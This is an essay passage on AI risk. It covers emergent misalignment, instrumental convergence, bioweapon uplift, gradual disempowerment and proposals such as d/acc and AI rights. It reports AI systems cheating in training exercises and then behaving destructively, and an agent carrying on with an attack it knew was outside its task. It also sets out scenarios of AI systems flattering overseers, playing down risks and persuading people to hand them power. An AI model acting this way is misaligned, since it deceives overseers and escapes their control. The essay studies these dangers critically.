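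In a second version, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. The model learned to write the same bad code, but its other answers hardly changed. Training on flawed code was therefore not enough to make it behave badly elsewhere. Its conduct seems to have depended on whether the examples showed the kind of character who would secretly give someone dangerous code.

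*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, provides further support for this. The researchers identified a pattern of activity inside the model that they associated with a "toxic persona", and strengthening it made harmful answers more common. Training the model on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore its normal behaviour.

Amodei describes a similar problem at Anthropic in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The company told Claude not to cheat in its training exercises, but some exercises rewarded cheating. Claude learned to cheat and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic largely solved the problem by telling Claude it was allowed to cheat in those exercises.

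These results show that a model's good traits may come together, as a decent person's often do, and that its bad traits may too. People rarely change this quickly. A programmer who cuts corners at work doesn't usually start to admire tyrants within a week. The model's conduct could also get much worse without any decline in its ability to program or answer questions, as we would expect from Bostrom's thesis.

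### Whether capable agents will seek power

Some writers go further and argue that capable AI will tend to seek power whatever its final goal. In the same paper, Bostrom pointed out that certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in existence, help with nearly every final goal, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This *instrumental convergence thesis* is a large part of why people fear AI that has no ill will towards anyone.

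The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning runs together three claims:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The fear of catastrophe depends on the third claim, but the usual arguments mostly support the first. Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world.

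A common reply is that developers will fail to give AI the right goals. Thorstad accepts that they will sometimes fail, but says the size of the error matters. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. He thinks the standard examples of failure come mostly from very simple systems, such as a game-playing program that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

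Thorstad also considers the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of an AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

Thorstad's distinction between the three claims is convincing, but GPT-4o's refusal is weak evidence about what an AI would do. A system can know the right answer without acting on it, as when an agent acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task but carried on. Betley's experiment also shows how easily training can change the values behind a model's answers.

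Having several goals does not by itself make an AI safe. An AI that wanted staples as well as paperclips would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips. Thorstad does not rob banks because some of his goals involve concern for other people. To apply his argument to AI, we would need to know that an AI has similar scruples and would keep them under strong temptation.

The argument from power-seeking may not need "many" agents either. Thorstad examines a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that requires only that some misaligned systems seek power over humans. A society can survive a few would-be dictators if everyone else can stop them, so the next question is whether a power-seeking system would be so far ahead of the rest that they couldn't stop it. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the third claim, not that the claim is false.

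### People who have both the wish and the ability

Even if AI systems want nothing for themselves, they could weaken one restraint on dangerous people, their lack of expertise. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that mass killing requires both the wish and the ability, and that few people have had both. Someone able to make and release a deadly virus probably has a doctorate in biology, is disciplined, and has a promising career and a lot to lose, so they are unlikely to want to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, but usually doesn't know how.

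On this view, abler people are less dangerous than their abilities alone would suggest because those abilities take years to acquire, and people who can spend years acquiring them tend to have other plans for their lives. By guiding a loner through each step, an AI could supply a virologist's skills to someone who has neither the years of training nor a virologist's reasons for restraint.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million wants to cause mass death and one in 100,000 knows how. If the desire and the knowledge were unrelated, we would expect 0.08 people among eight billion to have both, which means there would most likely be nobody. If AI gave the knowledge to one person in a hundred, we would expect 80 such people, and if it gave the knowledge to everyone, 8,000. If skilled people are less likely than others to want mass death, as Amodei thinks, the number today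 is even lower and the increase would be larger.

Amodei acknowledges that some skilled people have wanted to kill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists and killed 14 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Aum's record also supports an objection to Amodei, that advice from an AI might not be enough because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. The cult had scientists, money and laboratories, but its attempts to use biological weapons, before it turned to sarin, failed. Amodei replies that AI could also help someone find and fix problems over weeks or months, as technical support does with a computer. Aum's failures may have been of this kind, but only experiments could show whether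 such help would have been enough.

States are a more serious exception. The scientists who helped the Soviet Union stockpile smallpox had stable careers, and the weapons were part of their job. Having a lot to lose may stop a virologist from acting alone, but it can make her more obedient if her employer asks for a weapon. The link Amodei describes therefore protects us mainly from individuals and small groups.

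Defenders, who far outnumber attackers, would also have AI and could use it to detect outbreaks sooner and develop vaccines faster. Amodei doubts that this would be enough in biology, because a virus can spread by itself, while a defence has to reach huge numbers of people quickly. Defence may be easier in computer security, where a developer can send a fix to millions of machines in a day.

A model could also provide some of the restraint that the attacker lacks. A human virologist might refuse to help a stranger make a weapon, and developers train their models to refuse too. A company that runs its model on its own computers can add further checks and block suspicious users. It loses that control once it publishes the weights, because anyone with the right hardware can retrain the model. Betley's team needed only about 6,000 examples to turn a helpful assistant hostile, and they weren't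 trying to make it help with weapons.

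## Mutual dependence and the spread of power

Good values and the fear of losing a career can restrain people, but most people are also restrained because they need others and others can hurt them. Throughout history, clever people who cared little about others have still had to pay workers, keep allies and avoid making too many enemies. This may explain why human intelligence has mostly served humans, even when the people using it were selfish. If so, we need to know whether AI systems, or their owners, would face the same restraint.

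### Hobbes and Hume on equals

Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that people differ in strength, but not by enough to make anyone safe, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others in the same danger. He thought minds were even more equal than bodies, except in science, which few people know. He argued that prudence comes from experience, and everyone gains the same amount in the same time. Hobbes took most people's belief that they are wiser than their neighbours as further proof of equality, since everyone seems content with their share.

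Hobbes thought this equality leads to conflict. Two people who want the same thing have similar hopes of getting it, so they become enemies, and each has a reason to strike first. Without a power that can "keep them all in awe", they live in a war of everyone against everyone. But equality also gives them a reason to make peace, because nobody is strong enough to feel safe in such a war. Each person should therefore be willing to give up the freedom to take whatever he likes, if others do the same.

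Hobbes's social contract makes sense only for someone whom others can threaten. People are vulnerable when they sleep, but an AI system doesn't sleep, and if it had copies in several countries, it could survive a plot against any one of them. Hobbes also claimed that people gain equal experience in equal time. This fails for AI, because a thousand copies that pool what they learn can gather a thousand years of experience in one year. For now, though, AI systems depend on people to run power stations and make chips, which gives people some bargaining power.

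A century after Hobbes, David Hume considered a much greater inequality in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argued that people keep rules of justice and property because they find them useful. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property, and in a shipwreck nobody would respect it. He then imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not owe them justice, so they would keep their possessions only by our permission. *Hume on Resentment* interprets the passage as limiting true society to rough equals, whose interests help to determine its rules.

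Hume thought that humans stood in this position towards animals. He added that Europeans had imagined themselves in the same position towards Native Americans, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and also those of humanity, the gentleness that was supposed to protect the weak. Europeans also underestimated the power of the people they ruled. In 1791, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled. They eventually defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti in 1804.

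Many philosophers reject Hume's moral claim because it seems to imply that we owe no justice to anyone too weak to hurt us, such as a baby. But his account can still be useful as a prediction. When a stronger group neither needs nor fears a weaker one, the weaker group has to rely on the stronger group's kindness.

### Gorillas, elephants and gnats

The history of human intelligence looks less reassuring from other species' point of view. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of humans and gorillas separated about ten million years ago, and the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions. When people say that intelligence has brought great benefits, they mostly mean benefits to the species that had it.

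In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo turned the comparison into what he called the "second species argument":

1. People will build AI systems far more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will act independently and pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

The comparison with gorillas mainly supports the step from the first three claims to the fourth. It gives little reason to believe the second or third, because gorillas did not shape human minds, whereas developers choose what AI systems learn and test how they behave. Russell relies on this difference when he proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and keep trying to find out.

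Mountain gorillas show how one species' survival can depend on another's decisions. Around 1980 only a few hundred were left, largely because people had hunted them and cleared their forests. There are now just over a thousand. Governments guard them, vets treat them, and in Rwanda each tourist pays $1,500 for a visit. But the gorillas had no say in this, and they couldn't stop people who decided to turn the rest of the forest into farms.

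Grace replies that more intelligent species don't always dominate less intelligent ones. Elephants don't rule gnats, and they don't obviously have more control over their surroundings than gnats do. She thinks power also depends on advantages that AI systems may lack, such as money, social standing, allies, trust and legal rights, and she knows of no reason why intelligence should eventually outweigh all of these. But she adds that persuasive systems might talk people into giving them power, for instance by claiming to be an oppressed minority.

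Grace's example shows that a difference in intelligence isn't enough to produce domination. But gnats live safely alongside elephants partly because elephants have no use for what gnats need. By contrast, people and gorillas both need land, and people and AI systems both need electricity and physical space. A growing AI economy could therefore harm people even if no AI system aimed to rule them.

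A newcomer can also gain allies by taking sides in other people's quarrels. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. The Spaniards had steel, guns and horses, but they could hardly have conquered the empire without thousands of Indigenous allies who wanted to end Inca rule. An AI system that began without allies might gain them in the same way, because rival governments and companies would each want its help.

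### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose power without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen through ordinary competition, in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on course partly by deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a further reason to serve people.
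3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will be better at collecting the reward.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since companies can use money to influence laws, and laws can make them richer.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to survive.

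The dependence in the second step is easy to overlook because it has always existed. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have money mostly because companies need their work. If AI did the work, people would no longer earn the wages that let them buy what companies make.

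States also need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this is partly why governments built schools and extended the vote. This dependence also limits what rulers can do. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with automated police and soldiers wouldn't have to worry about such refusals.

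Culture also depends on people, because an idea that harms its believers too badly tends to disappear along with them. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and have only a few members left. If AI systems could produce, spread and act on ideas themselves, even an ideology hostile to human life could survive without human followers.

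Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people might live well on investments or government payments but have little influence over what the economy produces. In *absolute* disempowerment, they couldn't afford necessities, because AI-run companies would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might still be cheap. Hume's world of abundance, where nobody needs property, would require land, energy and raw materials to be plentiful, as well as the things AI is good at making.

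Rising wages wouldn't necessarily be a sign of safety. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages first rise as automation makes the remaining human work more productive, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. The model assumes, and so doesn't show, that machines will eventually take over every task. If they do, workers could be doing better than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

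Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who now support the state through taxes would then depend on it for money. If the state stopped serving them, they could not withhold taxes or live on wages instead.

### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy to countries that earn much of their income from oil or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. Such countries tend to do worse than others, which economists call the *resource curse*. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A ruler with an oil field has less financial reason to build schools, and an owner of labour-replacing AI might have almost none.

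Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil eventually runs out, which gives a government some reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs people to run its offices and army. AI wouldn't run out, and it could also do those jobs. They grant that parents would still want human teachers, but argue that governments would have less reason to pay for schools.

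But oil states have differed greatly from one another in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Each kept the same ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

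Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the wealth when they fear a revolt, as Oman's sultan had reason to after a long rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an AI-powered government. Such a government could use surveillance and drones to prevent revolts, and a ruler who had made concessions could later withdraw them. Their argument agrees with Hume's account, in which people have to be able to make their resentment felt.

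Norway is a better precedent. Its government put oil money into a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen, and Norwegians are among the best-off people in the world. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and Drago and Laine think few countries could copy it quickly.

Researchers also disagree about how strong the resource curse is. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect on democracy depends on who receives the money as well as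 how much there is.

Pensioners are another difficult case for both arguments. Rich democracies spend about 8% of their national income on public pensions, although most pensioners no longer work. Their votes seem enough to protect them, but they live among working people who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the police and officials who uphold their rights are also human. So pensions show that people can keep their influence after they stop working, but not that they could keep it if nobody worked.

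### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different objection, that job losses would concentrate power among some humans rather than take it from all of them. If people stopped earning wages, income would go to the humans who own AI systems and other property. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax that pay. The people in charge of leading companies and states could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a solution. The writer guesses that, with technical alignment solved, total disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

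The objection weakens the sixth step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument more than the earlier ones. For someone who owns no property, it may not matter much whether power passes to AI systems or to a few dozen people. Ownership could also become a formality if the owners can't understand what their AI managers are doing. The objection depends on those managers being honest, and the writer accepts that the conclusion could change if they are somewhat misaligned. In one scenario in the notes, people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the risks, and gradually let them spend more resources on the systems' own purposes.

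Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these forecasts describe a society moving towards disaster, with each loss of influence leading to another and no serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour can cause a run on a sound bank, and fear of losing their jobs could likewise lead people to organise against AI long before most of them lost those jobs. Jedlička concludes that the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself, and that these reactions could change the course of history in many different ways.

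This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats disempowerment as a smooth decline. But resistance has often worked because employers and governments needed the people resisting. A strike does less damage if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Opposition would therefore have the best chance while people's work was still necessary. But if wages rise before they collapse, many people may see little reason to oppose AI at that stage.

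### Eight billion brains and a few sets of weights

Human intelligence has stayed widely spread even in very unequal societies, because everyone has a brain and nobody can accumulate more than one. A rich employer can hire thousands of people but loses the use of their intelligence when they resign. With AI, whoever controls a model's weights and enough hardware can put millions of copies to work without relying on people who might refuse.

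Jedlička writes that seven large American technology companies (including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia) and a handful of others control leading AI research, with support from investors and government agencies. The list mixes companies that build models with companies that supply chips or money, but it correctly implies that few organisations can afford to compete. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, about $90 for every person on Earth (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

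Models with openly published weights spread the ability more widely, but they still trail the best closed models. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 in September 2026. The leading open model that month, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 46.3 according to Xiaomi (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*). This gap can't be converted directly into time, but in October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind on average. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, a three-month lag means open models can handle tasks about 60% as long.

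That might be close enough to stop the leading companies from charging whatever they like. It gives less protection in a conflict, where a small lead can be decisive. People with free weights also need hardware to run them. Even in compressed form, a model with a trillion weights takes up several expensive chips, and a company with 100,000 chips could run far more artificial workers than a village with one small server. People can rent access from the large companies, but the companies can raise the price, limit what the model will do or end the service.

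### Spreading the means of defence

In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to protect people without relying on one trustworthy company or government. He called it "d/acc", where *acc* stands for acceleration and *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to resist an attack than to carry one out. Examples include better air filters and vaccines against pandemics, more secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. Buterin argues that when defence is easier, smaller groups can live as they choose without a powerful protector. Switzerland's mountains, for instance, have helped it stay independent.

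In Hobbes's terms, such technologies would make people more equal by making the weak harder to attack. They also avoid one danger of spreading every ability equally. A filter that removes viruses from the air, for example, doesn't help anyone make one. Many tools are harder to classify. A program that finds security flaws can help a company fix them or a criminal exploit them.

Buterin himself doubts that a balance among many AI systems would last without effort. The people who run Ethereum have tried to keep any one program or group from dominating the network. He reports that the most widely used program's share fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people coordinated to reduce it. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to become dominant, so they may be harder to restrain.

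Defensive technology also does little to reduce economic weakness. Encryption can protect people's bank accounts from thieves, but it can't give them more money or stop a data centre company from outbidding them for land.

### Trading with AI systems

Another proposal would give AI systems themselves a reason to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider a situation where people can switch off or retrain any AI system whose goals they dislike. A capable system with different goals would then have a reason to attack first, and people would have a reason to stop it before it could. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma played once. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Each side could then profit from years of trade and would lose those profits in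 a war.

The proposal depends on people having something to sell. The theory of *comparative advantage* explains why they would, even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write ten reports an hour to a person's one, and is a thousand times better at research. If it earns $100 an hour from research, the six minutes it spends on a report cost it $10. It therefore gains by paying a person less than $10 to write the report. The person gains from any payment above 10 cents, which is all she would earn from an hour of research.

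As people build more chips, more AI copies can do the most valuable research, so each additional hour of AI time becomes worth less. The table shows what happens to the person's pay.

| | Few chips | More chips | Very many chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an AI hour spent on research | $100 | $10 | $2 |
| Cost of having AI write one report | $10 | $1 | $0.20 |
| Most a person can earn per hour | $10 | $1 | $0.20 |

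Comparative advantage guarantees that trade is better than no trade, but not that people can live on what they earn from it. Trade benefits both sides in every column, since the person always earns more from reports than from research. But if she needs $5 for each hour she works to pay for food and rent, she can live on her wages only in the first column. Even there, her pay won't be enough if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy so far that the cost of her food and rent more than doubles.

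Horses were in a similar position in the twentieth century. They could still pull carts, but once tractors and lorries were cheap, their work was often worth less than their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can vote and own land and shares. They could live on rent, dividends or government payments even if nobody would pay much for their work.

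This creates a difficulty for Salib and Goldstein, because anyone who expects humans to stay in control by owning everything has less reason for confidence if AI systems can own property too. AI systems with savings would have something to lose in a war, and might defend the courts that protect everyone's property. But they could also buy up what people own, or come to prefer rules that protect only AI systems.

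*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal entity called an "A-corp" for AI agents, accepts that A-corps might come to control much of the economy. It argues that the income from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments could distribute it through tax credits or a basic income. It says other kinds of disempowerment will need political remedies.

A basic income would solve the problem in the table, but only for as long as people could make the government keep paying it. Norwegians could insist on a share of the oil money because they controlled their government before the oil arrived. Most people today still do work that employers need and pay taxes that governments rely on. They would therefore have more power to demand a lasting share of AI's income now than after AI had replaced most of their work.
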